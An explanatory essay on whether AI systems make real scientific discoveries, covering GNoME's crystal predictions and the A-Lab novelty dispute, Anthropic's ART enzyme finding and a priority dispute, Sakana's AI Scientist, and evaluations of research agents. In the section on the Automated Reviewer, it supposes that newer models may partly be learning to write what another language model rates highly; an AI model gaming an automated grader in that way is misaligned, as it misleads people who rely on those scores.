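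That is a great improvement in searching, but it shows only that the network was good at predicting the results of another calculation. Merchant and colleagues ran a more accurate version of DFT, and about 84% of the compounds of two or three elements still came out as stable. They also compared GNoME's list with crystals that chemists had made independently, and 736 matched. These matches give experimental support to about one in 500 of the 381,000 predictions. Chemists had not tried to make most of the others, so the lack of a match does not mean that those predictions are wrong.

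### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) appeared on the same day as the GNoME paper and seemed to supply the missing experiments. The team had built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. They took predicted compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Two of the team were also authors on the GNoME paper.

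For each target, a program trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. Other programs used this pattern to estimate what the sample contained. If less than half of the sample was the target, the A-Lab tried another recipe.

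The A-Lab chose new recipes by working out where a reaction had stalled. An early recipe for one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, first produced two very stable compounds, and turning those into the target released only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The A-Lab found a route through a different compound whose last step released 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The researchers made two more by regrinding and reheating failed samples themselves. Chemists often spend months on one new compound, so the result attracted a lot of attention.

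### Were the compounds new?

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 and concluded that none of them was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes:

- In 18 samples, the calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one so badly that it proved nothing.
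- In eight, the A-Lab team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one before comparing it with the measurement.
- In 24, there was no evidence that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version.
- In three, the compound was correctly identified but someone had already reported it.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, is the clearest example of the problem with order. Magnesium and nickel atoms can occupy the same kinds of positions in an oxide crystal. The Materials Project predicted they would form a regular pattern, which would have been a new compound. But they can also fill the positions at random, and chemists have studied such random mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide for many years.

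The regular pattern would have produced an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, and the measurement had no such peak. The spacing of the atoms also pointed to a random mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as one would expect if a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel, scattered at random. The robots had mixed the ingredients in the right proportions and made a material that was already known.

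X-rays can't always show whether a crystal is ordered or disordered. Five of the compounds contained lead and antimony, and one of these also contained tin. An antimony atom has only one more electron than a tin atom, so the two scatter X-rays almost identically, and an ordered crystal looks nearly the same as a disordered one. Leeman and colleagues could not rule out order in the compound with tin, but they argue that anyone claiming a new material has to show why a known one does not explain the measurements.

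Leeman and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed the X-ray patterns from published graphs, and they acknowledge that someone could improve on their fits. But the missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄ and the earlier reports of known compounds don't depend on fine details.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team write that by "novel" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and re-analysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 out of 57, or 63%. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The paper's title used to end in "novel materials" and now ends in "inorganic materials".

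The confirmed 36 are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues tabulated. The critics could also still be right about the confirmed samples, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. A sample could be a known disordered compound, as Leeman and colleagues believe, and still be one of the confirmed 36. The two groups still disagree about how convincing some of the X-ray fits are. Szymanski and colleagues concede the main point about novelty in their correction, and the paper now mentions earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

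The robot is still useful. It tried 353 recipes with little human help, and about 30% of them produced the target. The failures were informative too. DFT calculations predicted that La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would be stable, but every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists make LaMnO₃ routinely, yet DFT wrongly rates it as highly unstable. If that error were corrected, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer be predicted to be stable.

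### Doubts about GNoME's list

Cheetham and Seshadri, experimental chemists with decades of experience finding new compounds, examined GNoME's predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found "scant evidence" of any that were credible, new and useful.

Some entries in the database are impractical. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, so about 11% of the 384,870 entries include one of these six elements.

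The more serious objection, which Leeman and colleagues had raised about the A-Lab, was that elements predicted to occupy separate, regular positions can mix at random in a real crystal. GNoME often separates very similar elements in this way. In the predicted compound TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix, producing a minor variation on a known structure. The calculation does not account for this mixing because it applies to absolute zero, where disorder gives a crystal no advantage. At furnace temperatures, disorder lowers the free energy, which determines which arrangement forms.

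Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found that every one was based on a known structure. That sample is too small to rule out the claim by Merchant and colleagues of 45,500 new structure types, which would account for at least 12% of the list. If the claim were true, ten random picks would still include none of the new types up to 28% of the time.

A comparison across the whole database is more persuasive. Forcing atoms into separate positions usually makes a crystal less symmetrical. The two most common types of symmetry among known inorganic crystals account for about 16% of those crystals but only about 2% of GNoME's predictions. This suggests that artificial order affects a large share of the predictions, though it doesn't show how many are wrong.

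Cheetham and Seshadri credited GNoME with believable chemical formulas and expected some of its compounds to be new. They objected mainly to the phrase "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". In their view, GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds, and a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful. Google DeepMind told 404 Media, a technology news site, that it stood by all the paper's claims and that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Scientists did make the 736, but that does not answer the objection about disorder in the rest.

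### Later attempts to make predicted crystals

The same difficulty came up with MatterGen, Microsoft's program for generating new crystals. Its developers presented TaCr₂O₆ as a demonstration, but *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) points out that the compound they made was disordered. Chemists had already made a disordered form in 1971.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida have since tested a larger set of predictions. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), they tried to make 34 compounds that the Materials Project or two similar databases listed as stable or nearly so. None of the compounds came from GNoME's list, but the databases define stability the same way GNoME does. The researchers melted the elements together with an electric arc and heated some of the samples for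 another week.

| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, in a compound nobody had reported | 3 |
| The predicted structure with slight disorder, closely related to a known compound | 1 |
| The predicted structure, in a compound already known | 2 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered mixture | 11 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Something the researchers could not identify | 4 |

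Three of the 34 targets, or 9%, met the group's own standard for success, which requires both the predicted order and a compound nobody had reported. Arc melting is quick and cheap but doesn't suit every compound, so some of the failed compounds might form by another route. Success also depends heavily on the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. A general success rate for "predicted stable crystals" therefore means little unless we know which crystals the researchers tried.

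### Hidden measurements and long lists

The CASP assessors compared AlphaFold's predictions with measured protein structures, so errors in the predictions would have shown up in its accuracy figure of 0.96 ångströms. GNoME's 80% hit rate came from checking predictions against DFT calculations, not experiments. An error in DFT would not lower that rate, because the same calculations determined which predictions counted as hits.

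GNoME's 736 matches are its closest equivalent to a CASP result, because chemists had made those crystals without its help. But CASP scores each team on a fixed set of proteins, so bad predictions lower the team's score, while GNoME's match count could only rise as its list grew. Adding another 100,000 crystals would probably produce a few more matches even if nearly all of them were impossible to make. The matches show that GNoME can find real crystals, but they don't show what share of its predictions are real.

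Some of this difference comes from the subject. Every CASP protein exists, so a prediction that disagrees with a good measurement is usually wrong. When a chemist fails to make a predicted crystal, either the prediction or the recipe may be wrong, and finding out which takes more slow laboratory work. This makes a test like CASP harder to run for crystals, but an untested prediction is still not a discovery. Three years after GNoME, Di Gianluca and colleagues wrote that few experiments had tested how often predicted but unreported compounds form across many combinations of elements.

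## Anthropic's enzyme finding and the dispute over who found it first

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory near San Francisco. AI agents had searched public DNA databases and found a row of repeated DNA next to an enzyme gene in some viruses. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company said that its model Claude had discovered the system "autonomously". As with most of GNoME's crystals, the experiments that would show how significant the find is have not yet been done. Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said that he had been studying the same system for years and had described it to Claude.

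### Phages, reverse transcriptases and CRISPR

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and jumbo phages have unusually large genomes. Cells normally copy DNA into RNA, but enzymes called reverse transcriptases copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria use some of these enzymes to detect invading phages, and some viruses use them to attack other viruses.

CRISPR is a bacterial defence against phages. A bacterium stores short pieces of DNA from past invaders in a row, with identical repeats between them. It copies the row into RNA and cuts the RNA into guides. Each guide leads a cutting protein, such as Cas9, to matching DNA. Researchers can supply their own guide to choose where the protein cuts, which is how CRISPR became a gene-editing tool.

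### A search with a short brief

Surveys of DNA databases usually look for relatives of known systems and sort them by features listed in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such surveys miss unusual features that aren't on the list. Human experts can spot these features, but the databases hold billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years. The team's six members, all Anthropic employees, wanted to know whether language models could spot them. Most science benchmarks don't test this skill, because their questions specify what to look for.

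The biologists gave Claude broad instructions. They asked it to search for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story. They also supplied five known examples but did not describe their exact prompts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

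The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Mythos 5 divided the work. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They started from 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins and picked out about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases. Then they scored 3,564 families of possible partners for these enzymes and wrote 19 reports for people to review. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

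One agent made the find during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase, it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked whether they resembled any known system or appeared in published papers.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene whose protein has no known function, and the array, a row of three to 21 repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Unlike CRISPR systems, ART has no nearby *cas* genes, which carry the instructions for proteins such as Cas9.

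### Ten more searches

Anthropic reran the search ten times with the same set-up and instructions, and none of the runs found the repeats, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). These reruns give a fairer idea of how often such a search works than the original run, which Anthropic announced because it had succeeded. If the true success rate were 26%, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20, so the real rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter.

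A second test suggests why the repeats are easy to miss. Anthropic gave the ART sequences to seven of its models and asked them to describe the system. The four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. One model's rate fell to 32% when the DNA was in files and the model had analysis tools. In 39% of those attempts, it never read a stretch of DNA long enough to include more than one repeat.

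The agents in the real search also wrote software to explore the databases, so finding the pattern depended heavily on whether one of them happened to read enough raw DNA in the right place. A good model could easily recognise the pattern, but finding it seems to have taken some luck.

### What the laboratory work showed

People did all the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his biologists suggested a broad area, Claude found the system and proposed experiments, and the biologists carried them out. Independent en Español's *Anthropic afirma que Claude encontró algo potencialmente transformador en nuestros cuerpos* quotes his account, but its headline mistakenly places the find in the human body, when ART occurs mainly in phages.

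The first check used data from 2022, when other researchers infected bacteria with a jumbo phage and recorded the RNA at different stages, without studying ART. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* identifies the phage as SA1. In these data, the array produced separate short RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The biologists then put the array into the bacterium *E. coli* and found short RNAs again. A phage that makes this much of these RNAs probably uses them, but neither result shows what they do.

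Anthropic acknowledged that other scientists had already identified the enzyme. In 2021 Abby Korn, Jason Gill and two co-authors described it in MarsHill, a jumbo phage from American pig farms. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that their paper also described a stretch of noncoding DNA next to the enzyme's gene. They proposed that an RNA was associated with the enzyme, but they didn't describe the repeats or the partner gene, which Anthropic says are new.

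| Claim about ART | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some jumbo phages carry the enzyme's gene | Korn and colleagues reported it in 2021 |
| An array of repeats and a partner gene lie beside it | Anyone can look for them in public DNA sequences |
| The array produces separate short RNAs | Anthropic's analysis of the 2022 data and its test in *E. coli* |
| The enzyme is active | None yet |
| The enzyme uses the short RNAs | None yet |
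| The system can edit genes | None yet |

Amodei wrote on X that Claude had found a "molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism", but added that the system's function and importance were unclear. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Excélsior's *Anthropic presenta descubrimientos biológicos impulsados por IA* reports that Amodei also told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary.

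His suspicion rests on an analogy. Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to test ART for those abilities, but the sample is small, and biologists are more likely to have studied a system closely if it turned out to do something useful.

Outside scientists mostly thought the work was interesting but at an early stage. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT who read a draft before publication, called the arrays "genuinely intriguing" and said they deserved further investigation. Anthropic chose to publish that comment, but CNN independently interviewed Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who also thought the finding worth pursuing. He said the results "don't demonstrate gene editing" and don't explain exactly what is happening. Dmitri Perrin of Queensland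 University of Technology said in Chip.pl's *Autonomiczne odkrycie w genomie gigantycznych fagów* (2026) that ART resembles CRISPR in its layout, but that there is no evidence it works similarly.

The work had not passed peer review when CNN reported on it in early October, and there are no reports of another laboratory repeating the experiments. Anthropic last changed its web page about the finding on 28 October, and the page still lists the function as unknown.

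### From a repeat pattern to a mechanism

Anthropic's announcement cites the discovery of the CRISPR repeats as an example of how great advances begin. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka found odd repeats in the DNA of *E. coli* and wrote that they didn't know what the repeats were for. Another 20 years passed before experiments showed that arrays of these repeats protect bacteria from phages, and researchers didn't turn Cas9 into a programmable cutting tool until 2012. The history supports Anthropic's point, but it also shows how much work it takes to turn a lead into an advance, and many other odd patterns in DNA have never led to anything.

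A newer example is closer to ART. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, Zhang's laboratory searched protein databases and used a protein language model to group the results. One group stood out because regularly spaced repeats accompanied the genes, much as in CRISPR. The laboratory found more than 20,000 of these proteins, mostly in phages, and called the systems TIGR-Tas. It also established that the repeats encode an RNA guide that works with the protein, which Anthropic has not done for ART.

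DRT9, a reverse transcriptase that bacteria use against phages, is an example of an enzyme whose mechanism has been worked out. Song and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Scientific Discovery Evaluation) found that infection raises the level of one of the building blocks of DNA, which triggers the enzyme to make long single strands consisting mostly of that building block. The strands probably sequester a protein that the phage needs to copy its own DNA.

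In *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, Tang, Žedaveinytė and Burman used electron microscopy to see how DRT9 is built. A short RNA holds a six-part complex together and also serves as the template for the new DNA. They also identified the parts of the enzyme where the DNA strand probably starts. Together, the two studies explain what triggers DRT9, what it makes, how it is built and how it probably affects the phage, none of which biologists know for ART.

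The next experiments on ART are fairly standard. Biologists can purify the enzyme, mix it with RNA from the array and see whether it makes DNA. They can also delete the array or disable the enzyme in a living phage and see whether the phage infects bacteria less well. To claim gene editing, they would also have to show that the system changes DNA at a chosen place and that a different RNA sends it to a different place.

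### Mestre's "jumbotrons"

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, spoke publicly on the weekend after the announcement. "They are the same systems we have been studying for years," he said of ART. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 while searching for new reverse transcriptases, and he and his colleagues nicknamed them "jumbotrons" after the jumbo phages.

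Mestre knows this field well. *UG/Abi*, which he wrote with Gao, Feng Zhang and other colleagues, had described a large family of bacterial reverse transcriptases. In 2023 ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre had advised, filed a patent on several reverse transcriptases, including the ones from jumbo phages. The filing lists him as a co-inventor.

His group hadn't published its work on jumbotrons, but The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other material that documented the research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said he had been talking with Mestre about the systems for years and that "many of us know" about them.

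Mestre says he worked on the enzymes for four years, but Korn's team had reported them before he started. Anthropic's claim is about the array and the partner gene, which Mestre says his group identified more than a year before the announcement. If his records confirm this, he knew about them first, but his lead was much shorter than four years.

Mestre also disputes Anthropic's description of the system. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports that he considers jumbotrons to be retrons, reverse transcriptases that make DNA from an RNA template of their own, and thinks they are nothing like CRISPR. The 2021 paper also called the MarsHill enzyme retron-like. Mestre thinks jumbotrons could still be useful for gene editing, because they might produce large amounts of DNA, which would help edit several genes at once.

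His more serious complaint is about how Claude came to find the system. Mestre and his colleagues had used Claude for three years to write code and draft papers. He had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on jumbotrons, and the group had shared unpublished results from their analysis of the 2022 infection data. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models, much as Tristan Buckmaster worried about his drafts in Codex.

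Mestre told elDiarioAR that he has no proof of this. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's biologists already knew about the sequences and deliberately steered Claude towards them. That would be worse for Anthropic, because the company would have misrepresented how the search worked.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, which is consistent with Mestre's account, since he hadn't published. It also said that "Claude was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. If that is true, Mestre's drafts are very unlikely to have reached the model through training, but nobody outside the company has confirmed Anthropic's statement. Anthropic didn't say in its reply whether the biologists had heard about jumbotrons from colleagues, which is possible if as many people knew as Shipman says. The dispute over who came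 first was still unresolved when Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) covered it on 16 October.

### Independent discovery or leakage

Mestre is suspicious partly because Claude was so quick, even though jumbotrons are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell apart from random DNA. But an agent could have made the finding from public information. The MarsHill genome had been available for five years, along with a paper that pointed to the enzyme and the DNA next to it. Anthropic's best models detected the repeats nearly every time they were given that DNA.

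Yoon and colleagues also traced the agent's observation to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This fits with the agent recognising a pattern rather than remembering someone's thesis, although outsiders can't examine the model to check.

Another preprint from the same week makes independent discovery more plausible. A team that included Stanford researchers used a model trained only on DNA, so its training data could not have included Mestre's drafts, and reported similar arrays next to a different family of enzymes. The two systems differ, but the preprint shows that AI can find this kind of array without private help.

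The ten failed searches count against both of Mestre's explanations. If Mythos 5 had learned about jumbotrons from his drafts, or if the instructions had pointed the agents towards them, at least one of the ten runs would probably have found the array again. Anthropic reported this result itself, but it had little reason to invent something that makes its search look unreliable. The failures don't rule out that Mythos 5 had faintly memorised the drafts and recalled them only once, or that biologists who had heard of jumbotrons picked the ART report out of the 19 because they recognised it.

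Mestre found it striking that both groups had used the same 2022 infection data, though he accepts that coincidences happen in a field where everyone does similar work. The overlap is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who wanted to know whether a jumbo phage makes these RNAs had good reason to check that data. A shared mistake, or the same arbitrary choice about where each repeat begins, would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

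Independent discovery seems more likely than leakage on the evidence so far, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. An outside auditor could get better evidence by searching Mythos 5's training data for passages from Mestre's drafts. Testers could also ask the model, without internet access, about details that can't be worked out from public DNA, such as the group's unpublished measurements. Correct answers would be strong evidence of a leak.

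Outsiders would need the full prompts, the choice of the five example enzymes and the session logs to check for steering. Logs are less useful for detecting a leak through training, as Google's team found with Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems. Repeating the search with a model from a company that never had access to the drafts would avoid this problem. If that model found the array, it would show that an AI system can find it without the private material, although Claude might still have used that material.

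If an audit ruled out both leakage and steering, Mestre's unpublished work would provide a check on Claude's finding, much as hidden protein structures provide a check on predictions in CASP. It would show that Claude had found, without help, something a specialist had also found and thought worth years of study. This would strengthen the evidence that Anthropic's agents can make new discoveries, although Anthropic would have a weaker claim that this finding was one.

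## AI systems that run studies and write papers

Anthropic's agents found a lead in DNA data, but people had to do the laboratory work. Most machine learning experiments run entirely on computers, so an AI system can attempt a whole study, from choosing a question to writing the paper. Experts can then judge the paper as they would any other. The systems tested so far can do the practical work, but specialists have mostly found their papers weak, and no automatic method can yet reliably tell which ones contain something new.

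### From an idea to a manuscript

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is probably the best-known of these systems. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in Nature, describes how it works. A person gives it a broad topic, and a language model proposes research ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for experiments. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that look too similar to published work.

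The system experiments in four stages. It first gets a simple version of the idea working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally changes or removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. Within each stage it tries many variants. A language model writes the code for each one, and the system runs it for up to an hour. If the code crashes, the system may try to fix it. If the code runs successfully, a model that can interpret images checks the graphs for faults such as missing labels. The system keeps refining the most promising variants, and a language model picks the best one to start the next stage.

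In one run, the AI Scientist studied networks that take shortcuts, like the X-ray model that learned to spot chest drains. It coloured handwritten digits so that the colour indicated the number, then tested whether slowing part of the network's learning would make it rely less on colour. Later it added collections of photographs and tried variations of the method.

To write the paper, the system fills in a conference template using its notes and graphs, and searches Semantic Scholar again for work to cite. The whole process takes several hours to more than 15 hours. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, then scores the paper.

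### One acceptance out of three

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop welcomed papers about failed ideas. Its organisers had agreed to the experiment. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. As planned, the team withdrew the successful paper, so the organisers never made a final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could still have rejected it, but according to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

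The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three typical submissions would average about two acceptances, and would get one or none about 22% of the time. One acceptance out of three is slightly worse than average, but three papers are far too few to measure how good the system is.

Lu and colleagues also picked the most promising outputs at each stage and then chose which papers to submit. They argue that the picking at each stage only saved money, because without it the system would have written the same three papers along with others. That is true, but readers can't tell how often the system writes a good paper without knowing how many others there were. Sakana AI says its staff submitted the three papers they considered best, but doesn't say how many they chose from.

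The successful paper reported a negative result. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the system tried to make a network better at combining familiar parts in new ways by penalising large changes in its internal representation from one step to the next. It tested this on made-up arithmetic expressions, where the penalty produced no significant improvement and sometimes made the network worse. The reviewers liked the clear account of a failure but wanted a better explanation of why the idea should have worked. Yamada and colleagues found inaccurate captions and a possible overlap between datasets. The system also credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 author instead of the two researchers who introduced it in 1997.

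The result is probably new but hard to call important, because it gives researchers a reason to avoid an idea that few of them were likely to try. Sakana AI's own researchers reviewed all three papers and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

### Peer review as a measure of discovery

Even a main-conference acceptance would be weak evidence of a discovery. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the conference's organisers sent some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS also doesn't ask its reviewers to check every line of a paper.

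Intology, another AI company, reported that the main proceedings of a 2025 language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Main proceedings are more selective than a workshop, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Because a developer can easily generate and submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted, neither acceptance shows how often the system behind it fails.

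Reviewers decide whether a paper is sound and interesting enough for a particular venue, rather than whether it reports a discovery. Most of the human papers they accept add modestly to what people know. A paper that passes review has met an ordinary professional standard, at least on that occasion.

Lu and colleagues built the Automated Reviewer because people can't read thousands of machine-written papers. It combines five reviews by a language model into one decision. They compared its decisions with ICLR's using balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers. Random guessing scores about 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its underlying model's training data. Human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment also scored 66%. Sakana AI concluded that the Automated Reviewer matches human performance.

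The equal scores hide very different mistakes:

| | Accepts papers that should be rejected | Rejects papers that should be accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% |
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |

"Should" here means only that the conference, or the other committee, decided that way. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because the two conferences received different papers. But a reviewer that accepts half of the rejected papers would be a poor filter for a system that can write hundreds of papers.

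Lu and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to argue that newer language models write better papers. The trend may well be real, because a lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly. But newer models may also be partly getting better at writing what another language model rates highly.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew the subject much better than a typical referee does. They gave an AI agent the main question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agent could search the web, but the answers weren't online yet. The researchers who had written each submission then graded the agent's paper on the same question as if they were conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

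One question was how well people can control "personas", the characters that language models take on. The other was how to build a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector should warn when new data differ too much from the data the model worked with before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful graphics processors.

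The persona paper received 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the detector paper received 1, a "strong reject". David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the detector paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this main conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing dense and the test data poorly chosen.

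The practical work went much better. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the relevant survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

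The agents' first ideas were good too, and both reviewers said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never looked for a seventh, though it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

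Each agent could have a second copy of the model review its draft, and over many rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included Nguyen's objection that failure with "six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, when it needed to design a better experiment. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and these reviews are only weak evidence that AI systems are better at judging research than at doing it.

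Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The persona agent also produced one minor result that interested the reviewers. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

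### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and both were on machine learning. The reviewers also co-wrote the study. Because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers, they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias.

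I expect a blind reviewer would also reject these papers, since both exceeded the page limit and the detector paper drew a conclusion its evidence couldn't support.

The study also lacks a human comparison. A capable researcher from outside the field might not have produced a NeurIPS paper either, given the same question and six days.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the software around the model had caused the poor results. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were again too small and its paper made no new contribution. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing. The rejections are good evidence that agents of mid-2026 could do the engineering but lacked the judgement. They are weak evidence about how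 long that gap will last, because both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which solved five of Bloom's Erdős problems soon afterwards.

### Claims without controls

In *TruthInsightBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap using 40 tasks from ten sciences, each based on a study published between 2018 and 2024. The agent gets the study's data and a description of what to investigate that doesn't hint at the answer. The study's identity, methods and conclusions stay hidden. The researchers first made sure that at least two of each study's main results could be derived from the data alone.

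One chemistry task shows the kind of caution the benchmark tests for. The data concern tiny delays when light knocks electrons out of molecules. The curves contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect, but the spikes might also come from the mathematical method used to fill in the curve between measured points. A careful scientist would try a second method to see whether the spikes remain.

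A language model scores each claim on 29 items, which fall into six groups. The table gives the share of available points that the four agents earned:

| | Points available | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| Can others trace the claim back to the data? | 45 | 78–81% |
| Does it survive changes in data or method? | 15 | 9–14% |
| Did the agent use controls to rule out other explanations? | 15 | 11–16% |
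| Does it hold in independent data? | 10 | under 1% |
| Is it new? | 10 | 83–87% |
| Did the agent name a test that could prove it wrong? | 5 | 29–33% |

The agents documented their work well but rarely tried to disprove their own conclusions. The near-zero figure for independent data is partly due to the benchmark, because some tasks contain only one dataset. But the agents could have run more controls, because the benchmark's builders chose studies whose data allowed them.

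The four agents' overall scores ranged only from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. All four ran on the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its reasoning mode switched off, so the test compared the software around the model. The model was also a weak choice for measuring what AI can do, because it scored about half as much as the leaders on EurekaBench. Yang and colleagues conclude that genuine discovery "remains out of reach", but a test of one mid-range model can't support such a broad conclusion.

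A score near 60 also makes the reports look better than they were. The two best claims in each report contributed about 44 of a possible 80 points. The other 15 or so came from two bonuses, each worth up to ten points, for making several decent claims and for matching the hidden conclusions. Because the first bonus is capped at ten, matching must have added at least 4.7 points on average. The agents therefore often reached part of what the original scientists had found, but they didn't do the checks that would have given anyone a reason to believe it. The model may also have seen some of the studies in training.

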